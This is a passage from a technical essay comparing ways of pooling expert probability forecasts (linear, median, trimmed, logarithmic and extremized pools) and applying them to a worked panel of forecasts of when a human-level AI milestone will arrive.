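variance of linear pool ≥ average of the forecasters' variances ≥ variance of quantile average

The variance of the linear pool is the average of the individual forecasts' variances plus a term for the disagreement between them. Quantile averaging adds no such term, and its variance is usually below the average. On the worked panel, the standard deviation is 127 years for the linear pool and 61 years for quantile averaging, while the square root of the average variance is 116 years.

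Cooke worries that the variance of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters are. The two bell curves from the first section, centred on 2044 and 2056, each have a standard deviation of 4 years, and so does their quantile average. If the second curve were centred a century later, on 2156, the quantile average would move to 2100 and its standard deviation would still be 4 years. The result would be a confident forecast of a year that both forecasters consider practically impossible. The linear pool's standard deviation would rise from about 7 years to 56.

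The same thing happens to the worked panel on the logarithmic scale. If E's median wait were 7,000 years instead of 70, the median of the log-year average would rise from 13 years to 32, but the pooled forecast would be no less certain, because σ would stay at 0.88. In plain years the problem is less clear-cut, because moving a lognormal curve later also stretches it, which raises the variance.

Cooke explains the shrinkage by looking at densities. The time a forecaster's curve takes to rise by a small step in probability is proportional to one divided by the density at that quantile. Averaging dates averages these times, so the pooled density at each quantile is the harmonic mean of the forecasters' densities there. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest value. For densities of 0.01 and 0.99, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is about 0.02. In the tails, where densities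 are low, this pulls the pooled density down towards the lowest one.

The strength of the objection depends on why the forecasts differ. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) describes quantile averaging as suitable when each forecast is a noisy estimate of a single distribution. The differences are then like sampling error, which a good average should cancel out. But if the forecasts describe rival possible futures, cancelling their differences loses information. On the expert panels that Cooke examined, statistical tests rejected the quantile average far more often than the linear pool.

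Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation. In one example, experts state how widely a pollutant will have spread 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and the goal is to estimate its spread at 15. A linear pool of the two distributions could be wider than either, which makes no sense for a distance between them. Averaging the quantiles gives a distribution between the two. The equivalent for timelines would be estimating when AI will be able to do three quarters of all office work from one forecaster's dates for half of it and all of it. Combining five people's forecasts of the same event is a different problem.

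Taylor and Meng's compromise is to draw parallel sloping lines across the cumulative curves and average the points where each line meets them. Horizontal lines would average dates, and vertical lines would average probabilities. Every angle gives the same mean, and every angle short of vertical gives a lower variance than the linear pool. They choose the angle by scoring it on past forecasts with known outcomes, which nobody has for human-level AI. The angle also depends on how the axes are scaled. They suggest a date axis that covers at least the 1% and 99% dates of every curve. On the worked panel, E's 99% date is more than 1,100 years away, so E would largely determine the scale and therefore what a 45-degree line means. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng let the slope change along the curve, because the best angle for the tails can differ from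 the best one for the centre.

### The median pool

The median pool takes the middle forecaster's probability at each date. For 2050 the panel's probabilities, in order, are 1.3%, 6.2%, 13.7%, 36.0% and 81.4%, so the median pool's S(2050) is 13.7%, and its S(2100) is 0.6%. C is in the middle at every date from mid-March 2027 onwards, so after the first few weeks the median pool is the same as C's forecast.

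Its great advantage is that extreme forecasts have little power over it. The table shows what happens to S(2050) if E becomes even more sceptical:

| | E's median is 70 years | E's median is 700 years | E is certain of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 27.7% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Average of years | 46.4% | 94.0% | undefined |
| Average of log-years | 23.9% | 42.7% | undefined |
| Median pool | 13.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% |

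Averaging the years lets one forecaster out of five, here E, move the pool from roughly even odds to near certainty. The linear pool limits E's effect to E's weight. The median pool doesn't change, because E was already above the median.

The median can also include answers of "never" by ranking them later than every date. For the 90% date, Müller and Bostrom left out 28 such answers. Including them would have raised the total from 142 to 170 and moved the median from about the 71st answer, in date order, to about the 85th. The median date would have been the same or later, but still finite.

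The median's robustness also has a drawback when the question is about the late tail. If D and E, two fifths of the panel, both became certain that the milestone will never arrive, the median pool would still give 13.7% for 2050 and 0.6% for 2100, while the linear pool would give 44.2% and 40.2%. Any group smaller than half the panel can become arbitrarily extreme without changing the median pool, as long as its members stay on the same side of the middle.

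Forecasters also have less to gain from exaggerating under the median pool. Suppose D believes that S(2050) is 36% and wants the published figure to match. Under the linear pool, D can achieve this by reporting about 77%. Under the median pool, a higher report from D changes nothing, and a report below 13.7% would push the result further from D's belief. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, prove that no forecaster can bring the median closer to their own belief by misreporting, whatever the threshold. Nobody therefore needs to know in advance whether 2050 or 2100 will matter. They had in mind cases where the outcome is too far away to reward experts for accuracy, such as long AI timelines.

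Wang and colleagues find little agreement on whether the mean or the median is generally more accurate for combining single-number forecasts. For whole distributions, *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than the linear pool if the experts are independent and each is well calibrated. Taylor and Meng point out that the median is still too wide in that case, but less so than the linear pool. The organisers of a large American project that collected Covid forecasts began by averaging quantiles and switched to the median within months, in July 2020.

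### Why the median of dates gives the same curve

Taking the median date at each probability gives the same result as taking the median probability at each date, provided the number of forecasters is odd and their cumulative curves are continuous and strictly increasing.

To see why, suppose there are five forecasters, and let q be the middle one of the dates at which they reach any given probability p. At least three forecasters reach p on or before q, so their cumulative probabilities at q are p or higher. At least three reach it on or after q, so theirs are p or lower. The middle of the five probabilities at q is therefore exactly p, which means the vertical median reaches p at date q, just as the horizontal one does. The same argument works for any odd number n of forecasters, with (n + 1)/2 in place of three.

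The median pool doesn't depend on the scale. Taking logarithms of the waits, or measuring them from a different year, leaves the dates in the same order, so the same date is still the median.

With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually the average of the two middle values, so the choice between averaging dates and averaging probabilities comes up again for those two forecasters. If C left the panel, they would be B and D. Averaging their probabilities gives an S(2050) of 21.1%, and averaging their dates gives 20.7%. For 2100, the figures are 2.0% and 1.3%. The gap would be much larger if the two middle forecasters disagreed more.

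### When the middle of the panel is empty

The median works well when plenty of forecasters are near the middle, but it can be unstable when the panel has split into two camps. If five forecasters give S(2050) as 5%, 5%, 5%, 95% and 95%, the median is 5% and the linear pool is 41%. If one forecaster then moves from 5% to 95%, the median rises to 95% and the linear pool to 59%.

One forecaster's change of mind moved the median by 90 points and the linear pool by 18. The median gives no warning of such a shift, because a reader who saw only the 5% would think the group was confident of arrival by 2050, when two of the five members thought the opposite. On the original panel, no single forecaster can move the median for 2050 outside the range from B's 6.2% to D's 36.0%. That range is wide, but it depends on the forecasts near the middle and not on the most extreme one.

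Laraki and Varloot describe the underlying weakness as a lack of diversity. When the forecasters' curves don't cross, the median pool is always one of the original forecasts rather than a combination of them, so it is exactly as confident as that one forecaster. If C's σ of 0.8 is too small, the median pool's σ is too small as well, however much the other forecasters disagree with C.

They propose another rule that resists exaggeration but represents minorities in proportion to their numbers. For five forecasters of equal weight, it amounts to adding six fixed values (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%) to the panel's five probabilities and taking the median of all eleven. On the divided panel this gives 40%, rising to 60% after one forecaster switches. These results are close to those of the linear pool.

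On the worked panel, the proportional rule has a surprisingly fat tail. S(2050) is 36.0%, and S(2100) is 20.0%, almost twice the linear pool's figure. E makes up a fifth of the panel and so controls the last 20% of the survival curve, which stays at 20% until E's own survival probability falls that low. As a result, the pool gives no chance of arrival between 2062 and 2219, though nobody on the panel believes anything like that. The curve has this strange shape because the rule resists exaggeration while still giving the minority influence, and it shows that a robust rule can have a fat tail.

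### Trimmed pools

Exterior trimming, a gentler way to limit extreme forecasts, drops the highest and lowest values at each date and takes the mean of the rest. Dropping one value from each end of the worked panel leaves B, C and D, so S(2050) is (6.2 + 13.7 + 36.0) / 3 = 18.6%, and S(2100) is 1.5%. Howerton and colleagues describe the median as the most extreme case of trimming, which removes everything but the centre.

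Removing one forecaster from each end affects the late tail very unevenly, because A contributed almost nothing to the linear pool's S(2050), while E contributed 59% of it. When most of a panel expects early arrival and a few members expect it much later, symmetrical trimming lowers S(2050), and so does taking the median. The same trim can also discard very different amounts of information depending on the panel's size, since one forecaster is 20% of a panel of five but 2% of a panel of fifty.

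On the divided panel, dropping the highest and lowest forecasts and averaging the rest gives 35%, which rises to 65% if one forecaster switches sides. That 30-point jump is larger than the linear pool's but only a third of the median's.

Interior trimming instead removes the central forecasts. Without C, the panel's S(2050) rises to 31.2% and its S(2100) to 13.0%. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) recommends exterior trimming when a group is so diverse that its linear pool is too wide, and interior trimming when its members are overconfident and not very diverse. AI timeline panels have features of both cases. Their members disagree a great deal, which favours exterior trimming, but that much disagreement is also a sign that their individual ranges are too narrow. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and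 Public Health*, report that a trimmed linear pool did best on longer-range Covid forecasts, where the individual models tended to be overconfident.

The method above finds the extreme forecasts by ranking the probabilities separately at each date. Another method ranks the forecasters by mean date and removes whole curves. The choice can matter when a forecaster gives "never" some probability. Suppose again that C puts 10% on "never" and keeps the same curve for the other 90%. C's mean date is then infinite, so the second method removes C, a fairly central forecaster, and keeps E. The pool of B, D and E has an S(2050) of 41.2%. Ranking the probabilities at 2050 removes A and E, as before, and gives 21.5%. For timelines, ranking by mean date has the same flaw as averaging the dates, because even a small probability of "never" makes the mean infinite, regardless of the rest of the forecast.

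## The geometric mean of odds and the logarithmic pool

Trimming and the median limit how far extreme forecasts can move the pool, whereas averaging log-odds gives extra influence to forecasters whose probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. The geometric mean of odds and the logarithmic pool both work this way, and people often treat them as the same rule. The geometric mean of odds pools the forecasters' odds for a single date, while the logarithmic pool multiplies their densities across all dates. The two rules agree on a yes-or-no question but can differ on a timeline, which has far more than two possible outcomes.

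### Averaging log-odds date by date

For each date t, convert every survival probability to log-odds, take the weighted average, and convert back:

ln[S_pool(t) / (1 − S_pool(t))] = w₁·ln[S₁(t) / (1 − S₁(t))] + … + wₙ·ln[Sₙ(t) / (1 − Sₙ(t))]

For 2050, the log-odds of A to E are −4.36, −2.72, −1.84, −0.58 and +1.47. Their average is −1.61, which corresponds to odds of 0.20 and a probability of 16.7%. The same steps for 2100 give 0.9%. Compared with the linear pool, averaging log-odds cuts the probability of arrival after 2050 by two fifths and after 2100 by more than nine tenths.

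Averaging log-odds separately for each date always produces a valid survival curve, because each forecaster's log-odds of survival fall over time and so does the average. Pooling the probabilities of arrival also gives the same forecast as pooling the probabilities of non-arrival. If we average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, the pooled probabilities of arrival and non-arrival generally don't add up to 100%. For 2050, the geometric mean of the five survival probabilities is 12.5% and that of the five arrival probabilities is 62.5%, which add up to 75%. Dividing both by 75% gives 16.7% and 83.3%, the same answer as averaging log-odds.

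Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, justifies the rule by treating log-odds as a measure of evidence. In Bayes' theorem, new evidence adds a number to the log-odds, and the size of that number is the strength of the evidence. If the forecasters all began with the same prior, the average of their log-odds is what someone with that prior would believe after seeing evidence of average strength.

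### Pooling the densities

The logarithmic pool applies the same idea to a whole distribution:

f_pool(t) = c · f₁(t)^w₁ · f₂(t)^w₂ · … · fₙ(t)^wₙ

Here fᵢ is forecaster i's density, the weights add up to one, and the constant c rescales the result to a total probability of one. Neyman illustrates the logarithmic pool with two weather forecasts. One gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric means are 67.1%, 13.4% and 8.9%. They add up to 89.4%, and dividing by that total gives 75%, 15% and 10%.

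*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rule's solution for bell curves. The pool is another bell curve, and its precision (one divided by the variance) is the average of the forecasters' precisions. Its centre is the average of their centres, with each forecaster's weight multiplied by their precision. Since the panel's waits are lognormal, the pool is lognormal too.

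Forecasters A to D each have a precision of 1/0.64 = 1.56, and E has 1/1.44 = 0.69. The average is 1.39, which gives the pool a σ of 0.85. E's effective weight in the pool's centre falls from 20% to 10%, and the weight of each other forecaster rises to 22.5%. The pooled median is 10.4 years. For 2050, z = (3.178 − 2.343) / 0.849 = 0.984, so S(2050) is 16.3%. S(2100) is 1.0%.

| | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Logarithmic pool |
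|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | early 2038 | mid-2038 | mid-2037 |
| S(2050) | 27.7% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| S(2100) | 10.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| S(2200) | 4.5% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

The medians are all within about a year of one another, while the probabilities of arrival after 2200 differ a hundredfold.

The logarithmic pool gives more weight to narrower forecasts, so E has less influence because E is more uncertain. If E kept the 70-year median but had the same σ of 0.8 as everyone else, the pool's S(2050) would rise from 16.3% to 21.8%. Its S(2100) would rise from 1.0% to 1.4%, even though E's own S(2100) would fall slightly. This weighting makes sense if narrow forecasts come from better information, but if they come from overconfidence, it gives the most weight to the most overconfident forecasters.

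The pool's width also doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters' medians are. If E's median wait were 7,000 years instead of 70, σ would still be 0.85. For the two bell curves centred on 2044 and 2056, the logarithmic pool equals the average of the dates, so Cooke's complaint about variance shrinkage applies to it too.

### How fast the tail falls

To compare the rules at distant dates, suppose that a forecaster's survival probability eventually falls like t^(−α). Doubling the wait then halves the probability if α = 1 and cuts it to an eighth if α = 3. Suppose two forecasters with equal weights have α = 1 and α = 3.

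The linear pool eventually decays at the rate of its slowest-decaying member, so its α is the smallest on the panel. Here the pool is ½·t⁻¹ + ½·t⁻³, which falls like t⁻¹ for large t.

When S is small, the odds are almost equal to S, so the two forecasts' log-odds are close to −ln t and −3 ln t. The geometric mean of odds averages these to about −2 ln t, so the pooled S falls like t⁻².

The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the densities, which are the slopes of these curves and fall like t⁻² and t⁻⁴. That mean falls like t⁻³, so the pooled survival curve falls like t⁻². Both geometric rules therefore give a tail whose α is the average of the forecasters' α values, weighted by the forecasters' weights in the pool.

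To put numbers on this, let t be the wait in decades, and suppose that both forecasters rule out the first decade and then follow these curves exactly:

| Wait | α = 1 | α = 3 | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | 12.5% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| 50 years | 20% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
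| 1,000 years | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The rules differ modestly after 20 years. After a century the linear pool gives five times as much probability as the geometric rules, and after a millennium fifty times as much. Adding more forecasters with α = 3 would not change the linear pool's exponent, but it would raise the exponent of the geometric rules, which would be 2.6 with four such forecasters and one at α = 1.

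The same thing happens to the pair who expected constant arrival rates of 10% and 1% a year. Their logarithmic pool has a constant rate of 5.5% a year, which leaves a 27% chance that the milestone takes more than 24 years. The geometric mean of odds gives 38%, and the linear pool gives 44%. At very long waits, the rate under the geometric mean of odds also approaches 5.5% a year.

Lognormal tails fall faster than any power of t, so the worked panel has no tail exponent α. The geometric rules average the forecasts' precisions (1/σ²) instead. In the far tail, both geometric pools fall like a lognormal with a σ of 0.85, whereas the linear pool keeps E's σ of 1.2.

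The choice of pool matters even when forecasters agree on the central date. Koliander and colleagues simulate two bell curves with the same centre and variances of 5 and 0.5. By their formulas, the linear pool has a variance of 2.75 and the logarithmic pool 0.91, so the more confident forecaster largely determines the logarithmic pool's tails.

### The zero-probability veto

If any forecaster gives an outcome zero probability, that outcome's geometric mean is zero, whatever probabilities the others give it. Koliander and colleagues call this the veto property and warn that it can cause problems. Mathematicians usually avoid it by requiring every forecaster to give every outcome a positive probability. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* requires only that at least one outcome have a positive probability from every forecaster. Otherwise, all the geometric means are zero and can't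 be rescaled to sum to one.

"Never" is the outcome on an AI timeline most exposed to a veto. Suppose again that C puts 10% on "never" and keeps the same curve for the other 90%, while everyone else gives "never" 0%. The logarithmic pool then also gives it 0%. The constant c cancels the factor of 0.9 on C's densities, so S(2050) is still 16.3% and S(2100) is still 1.0%. With the geometric mean of odds, C's doubt raises S(2100) from 0.9% to 1.5%, but the curve still goes to zero eventually. The linear pool gives "never" 2%.

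A majority can't overcome the veto either. If B, C, D and E all gave "never" 10% and A gave it zero, the logarithmic pool would still give it zero. The pool would give it 1.7% if A gave it one in a million, and 0.4% if A gave it one in a billion. Probably nobody can tell one in a million from one in a billion on a question like this.

The geometric mean of odds gives each forecaster a veto at each date. If one forecaster puts S(2050) at 0% or 100%, the pooled figure takes that value, whatever the others say. If one says 0% and another says 100%, the pooled figure is undefined. Near-certainty has almost the same effect. When A's S(2050) drops from 1.3% to one in a million, the geometric mean of odds falls from 16.7% to 2.9%, while the linear pool barely changes.

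This behaviour is sometimes right. In an example of Neyman's, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and reports probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98% for the three beds. A second person looks under the second bed and reports 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Anyone who trusts them both should conclude that the monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The logarithmic pool gives the third bed 94.6%, because multiplying the two people's probabilities keeps both findings. The linear pool leaves it at 49.98%.

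The argument depends on the low probabilities being well founded. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) give an example in which one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%, and the linear pool about 25%. They consider 3% sensible if the first forecaster is calibrated, because 0.1% then reflects strong evidence, while 50% reflects none. But if the event happens, the penalty under the logarithmic score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome) is 3.5 for the logarithmic pool and 1.4 for the linear pool. They also study how to learn the forecasters' weights from past results. An adversary who controls all the forecasts and outcomes can ruin any such method with a single confident mistake, so their proof that their own method works assumes calibrated forecasters.

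Nobody has a track record on AI timelines for events they gave a 0.01% chance over 70 years, so we can't check this kind of calibration. In the worked panel, A's 0.01% for 2100 comes entirely from the assumption that A's curve is lognormal. If A had the same median but a fatter tail that left 1% after 2100, the pooled S(2100) would rise from 0.9% to 2.0% under the geometric mean of odds, but only from 10.6% to 10.8% under the linear pool. So when an analyst has to fit the tails, the linear pool is sensitive mainly to the late forecasters' tails, while the geometric rules are sensitive to everyone's.

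The linear and logarithmic pools are also closest to the forecasters' distributions in different senses. Koliander and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. The linear pool comes closest when the average uses the forecasters' probabilities, because this penalises a pool for almost ruling out a date that any forecaster takes seriously. It therefore covers every date that some forecaster finds plausible. The logarithmic pool comes closest when the average uses the pool's own probabilities, because this penalises a pool for favouring a date that any forecaster has almost ruled out. It therefore concentrates on dates that no forecaster finds implausible.

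### Capping the extremes

The usual remedy for the veto is winsorizing, which replaces any probability beyond a chosen limit with that limit. With limits of 1% and 99%, any lower probability becomes 1% and any higher one becomes 99%. Unlike trimming, this keeps every forecaster in the pool. A survey with any answers of 0% or 100% needs an adjustment like this before anyone can average the log-odds.

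The trouble is that the cap largely determines the result. The table shows the geometric mean of odds under several caps, first for a panel in which A says that S(2050) is 0%, and then for the original panel at 2100:

| Cap | S(2050) if A says 0% | S(2100), original panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.9% |
| One in a million | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 16.1% | 3.2% |
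| 5% | 21.1% | 8.5% |

With five equally weighted forecasters, making the cap ten times smaller multiplies A's odds by about a tenth and the pooled odds by the fifth root of that, or 0.63. The pooled odds keep falling towards zero as the cap shrinks, so the choice of cap always affects the result. This choice matters even when nobody has said 0%. In the last column, a 1% cap raises the 2100 probabilities of A, B and C and more than triples the pooled probability.

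A cap that applies at every date also adds probability that no forecaster gave. If no forecaster's survival probability can go below 1%, the pool's can't either, so the pooled forecast gives "never" at least 1%, even if all five panel members gave it none. One could set the cap at the smallest probability these forecasters can state reliably, but for timelines that is mostly guesswork.

A smoother compromise comes from the Hölder pools, which Koliander and colleagues recommend mainly for settings between the linear and logarithmic rules:

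f_pool(t) = c · [w₁·f₁(t)^h + … + wₙ·fₙ(t)^h]^(1/h)

Setting h to 1 gives the linear pool, and letting h approach 0 gives the logarithmic pool. As long as h is above zero, no single forecaster has a veto, and the slowest-falling density dominates the sum at distant dates. The pool therefore keeps the smallest α, although it scales that tail down. For the pair with exponents of 1 and 3, h = ½ gives a 3.2% chance of a wait longer than a century, compared with 5.1% for the linear pool and 1.0% for the logarithmic pool. The analyst has to choose h instead of a cap, and that choice is just as hard to justify.

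### Updating before or after pooling

The best-known argument for the logarithmic pool is that it is externally Bayesian. A pooling rule has this property if, when everybody learns the same new evidence, updating the pooled forecast by Bayes' theorem always gives the same distribution as updating each forecast and then pooling. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits the term to a 1964 paper by Madansky.

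A simple test for timelines is to suppose that the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2036, ten years after the panel made its forecasts. Each forecaster updates by setting the probability of the ruled-out years to zero and scaling up the rest. C gave a 50% chance of a wait longer than ten years and a 13.7% chance of one longer than 24, so C's updated S(2050) is 13.7 / 50, or 27%. The updated figures for A, B, D and E are 10%, 19%, 47% and 86%.

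| Rule | S(2050): pool, then update | S(2050): update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 52% | 38% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 29% | 36% |
| Logarithmic pool | 31% | 31% |

Only the logarithmic pool passes. For dates after 2036, each updated forecast has density fᵢ(t) / Sᵢ(2036), so the geometric mean of the five updated densities is that of the original densities divided by a constant. Rescaling removes the constant, and the relative probabilities of any two remaining dates stay the same. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes this as stability when one eliminates hypotheses.

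The argument also works for evidence that makes some dates more likely without ruling any out. Each forecaster multiplies their density by a likelihood L(t), the probability of seeing that evidence if the milestone arrives at t. The pool contains L(t) raised to the sum of the weights. If the weights add up to one, this is L(t), the same factor we would use to update the pool directly. If they added up to two, the pool would count the evidence twice. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) notes that a pool of this form is not externally Bayesian if its weights add up to anything other than one.

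The linear pool gives two different answers because updating it shifts the forecasters' weights, which also makes its arrival rate fall. Updating the pool raises E's effective weight from 20% to 35% and cuts A's from 20% to 5%. Updating the forecasters first and then averaging them equally keeps each weight at 20% and loses that information. If the weights were also updated on the evidence, the linear pool would give 52% in either order. Whether they should be depends on what the weights mean, which is one of the issues behind the long-running dispute over posts such as *Average probabilities, not log odds*.

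The geometric mean of odds fails for another reason. It is externally Bayesian for a yes-or-no question if everyone agrees how strongly the evidence favours one answer. But the panel members disagree about how strongly a quiet decade favours arrival after 2050. A had put nearly all the probability of arrival by 2050 on the years up to 2036, so a quiet decade multiplies A's odds of arrival after 2050 by 8.7. It multiplies E's by only 1.4. The rule is therefore consistent for one question at a time but not for a whole timeline.

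Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian formula under certain conditions. Koliander and colleagues spell these out for densities:

- All the densities are positive at every date, so nobody has a veto.
- Apart from the rescaling, the pooled density at a date depends only on the forecasters' densities at that date, through a formula that is the same for all dates.
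- The forecasters share the same evidence and agree on its likelihood.

If the formula may vary from date to date, other rules also qualify, namely logarithmic pools multiplied by a fixed function of the date. An analyst could use that function to favour the 2030s, for example, regardless of what the forecasters think. If a unanimous panel must also get its own forecast back, only the ordinary logarithmic pool qualifies.

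Passing a single test proves little, because the theorem requires agreement for every possible piece of shared evidence. The median pool also gives 27% both ways for 2050, since C's forecast is in the middle before and after the update.

The condition about shared evidence limits the argument considerably. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes that external Bayesianity does not apply when each source has its own data. Everyone would know if a decade passed without the milestone, but one forecaster might privately learn something that multiplies their odds of late rather than early arrival by 32. If that forecaster has a weight of one fifth, the logarithmic pool's odds would only double. The pool therefore updates correctly on shared news but heavily discounts private news. External Bayesianity is a good reason to use the pool if you expect to keep revising a published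 forecast as events unfold, but a much weaker reason to think today's 16.3% is right.

### How the slicing of outcomes changes the answer

The result of a geometric pool depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. In Neyman's weather example, two forecasters put the probability of sun at 60% and 75%. With sun, cloud and rain as separate outcomes, the geometric pool gives sun 75%. If cloud and rain are combined into "no sun", the pool takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds of sun, 1.5 and 3. The mean is 2.12, which gives a probability of 68%. The linear pool gives 67.5% in both cases.

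The linear pool respects marginalization, which means that adding up the probabilities of outcomes before pooling gives the same result as adding them up afterwards. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists the lack of this property as a drawback of the logarithmic pool, to be weighed against the advantage of its external Bayesianity.

The geometric mean of forecasters' probabilities for a combined outcome is at least as large as the sum of the geometric means for its parts. The two are equal only if the forecasters agree on how to divide the probability between the parts. Splitting an outcome therefore lowers its pooled probability when forecasters disagree about that division, and it does so most where they disagree most.

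On the worked panel, the years up to 2050 have a geometric mean of 62.5% as a single outcome. With very fine slices, their total is 51.4%. The time after 2050 has 12.5% as one outcome and 10.0% in slices. Combining these gives four different values of S(2050):

| Up to 2050 | After 2050 | S(2050) |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome | One outcome | 16.7% |
| Fine slices | Fine slices | 16.3% |
| One outcome | Fine slices | 13.8% |
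| Fine slices | One outcome | 19.6% |

The top row shows the geometric mean of odds, and the row below it shows the logarithmic pool of densities. They are close on this panel only because splitting shrinks both sides by about a fifth. If a survey asked for a probability for each year until 2050 and then offered a single box for "later", its result would be near the bottom row, and the layout of the form alone would make its late tail larger.

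The same effect can lower or raise the pooled probability of "never". Suppose all five forecasters give "never" 10% and spread the other 90% over their usual curves. The logarithmic pool gives it 15%, which is higher than any forecaster's figure. The forecasters agree about "never" but disagree about the dates, so the geometric mean lowers the total probability of the dates, and rescaling then raises "never". *Information from coincidences* (2026) interprets minus the logarithm of the total before rescaling as the pool's average divergence from the forecasters. For the original panel, that total is 61%, and the missing 39% reflects how much the forecasters disagree.

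The geometric mean of odds would keep the unanimous 10% for "never", because it compares only two outcomes at a time, arrival by a date and arrival later. But it has the same problem with intervals. Subtracting its S(2100) from its S(2050) gives a 15.9% chance of arrival between 2051 and 2100, while pooling the panel's probabilities for that interval directly with the same method gives 11.0%. The linear pool gives 17.1% either way.

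Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the list of outcomes can determine how much of the evidence the pool reflects. Suppose two people share a prior about a possibly biased coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a separate 100. If they pool their probabilities for every possible sequence of tosses, they get exactly what someone who had seen all 200 tosses would believe. If they instead pool their probabilities for the coin's bias, the result has the right centre but reflects only half the data, as if one person had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses.

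A timeline has no natural division into outcomes. Years, quarters and decades all seem reasonable, and so does a single split at 2050. Using densities avoids an arbitrary choice for the finite dates, because as the slices get finer, the pooled forecast approaches the same limit whether the time until AI arrives is measured in years or log-years. It leaves open whether "never", or everything after the last date on a survey form, should count as one outcome.

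Koliander and colleagues prove that the only way to pool forecasts that is both externally Bayesian and consistent with marginalization is to use one forecaster's distribution and ignore the others.

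## Extremizing the pooled forecast

If five forecasters each give a 20% chance that a milestone arrives after 2050, the linear pool, the median pool and the geometric mean of odds all give 20% as well. Extremizing lets the pool be more confident than its members. The usual version multiplies the average log-odds by a number a greater than 1:

ln[S_ext(t) / (1 − S_ext(t))] = a · (average log-odds at t)

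Extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power a. With a = 1.5, the five forecasters' pooled odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and the pooled probability falls from 20% to 11%. The same step can be applied to other pools. On the worked panel, it lowers the linear pool's S(2050) from 27.7% to 19.2%.

The effect on the panel's geometric mean of odds is larger:

| Power | Arrival by end of 2031 | S(2050) | S(2100) |
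|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not extremized) | 14.8% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 0.08% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.0007% |

When the power is above about 1.9, the pooled probability of arrival after 2100 is lower than that of A, who expects the milestone sooner than anyone else on the panel.

### Why an average can be too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute the excess caution partly to random error. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so errors near either end mostly push the average towards the middle. Suppose the evidence supports 2%, but half the forecasters are 1.5 too low in log-odds and half are 1.5 too high. They will say 0.5% and 8.4%, which average 4.4%, while averaging their log-odds still gives 2%. Such error is therefore a reason to extremize the linear pool, but little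 reason to extremize the geometric mean of odds. Baron and colleagues say that it doesn't affect the median either.

Their other explanation applies to all three pools. Each forecaster knows that they have seen only part of the evidence, so they sensibly make a cautious forecast. When several people with different evidence all lean the same way, the group has more reason for confidence than any one of them. If five people start from 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 60%, someone who had seen all of it would have odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%, while the average of the five forecasts would still be 60%.

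### One coin flip or two

How far to extremize depends on how much of the evidence the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so anyone who sees the flip should give odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 2/3, that the coin is two-headed.

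Suppose two forecasters both report 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the correct pooled forecast is 2/3. If they watched separate flips of the same coin, the pooled odds are 2 × 2 = 4, which gives a forecast of 4/5. The odds should be raised to the power 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, but you can't tell from the two reports which case applies.

Satopää and colleagues generalize this into a partial-information model. They picture everything that bears on an event as a great many small pieces of information, some pointing towards it and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and correctly works out the probability from that. If all the forecasters know equally much, and each pair shares a fraction λ of what each of them knows, the extremizing factor for n forecasters is roughly

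n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

This holds when each forecaster has only a small part of the total information. The model uses a scale similar to log-odds, so applying its factor to log-odds is an approximation. For the panel it gives:

| Share of information in common | Factor | S(2050) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 12.9% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 6.4% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.8% |
| None | 5 | 0.03% |

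The factor is also larger when the forecasters know more. If each of the five had 30% of all the relevant information and shared half of it with each of the others, the factor would be about 2.0 instead of 1.7. Forecasts on hard problems, about which everyone knows little, therefore need less extremizing.

### Where 1.73 comes from

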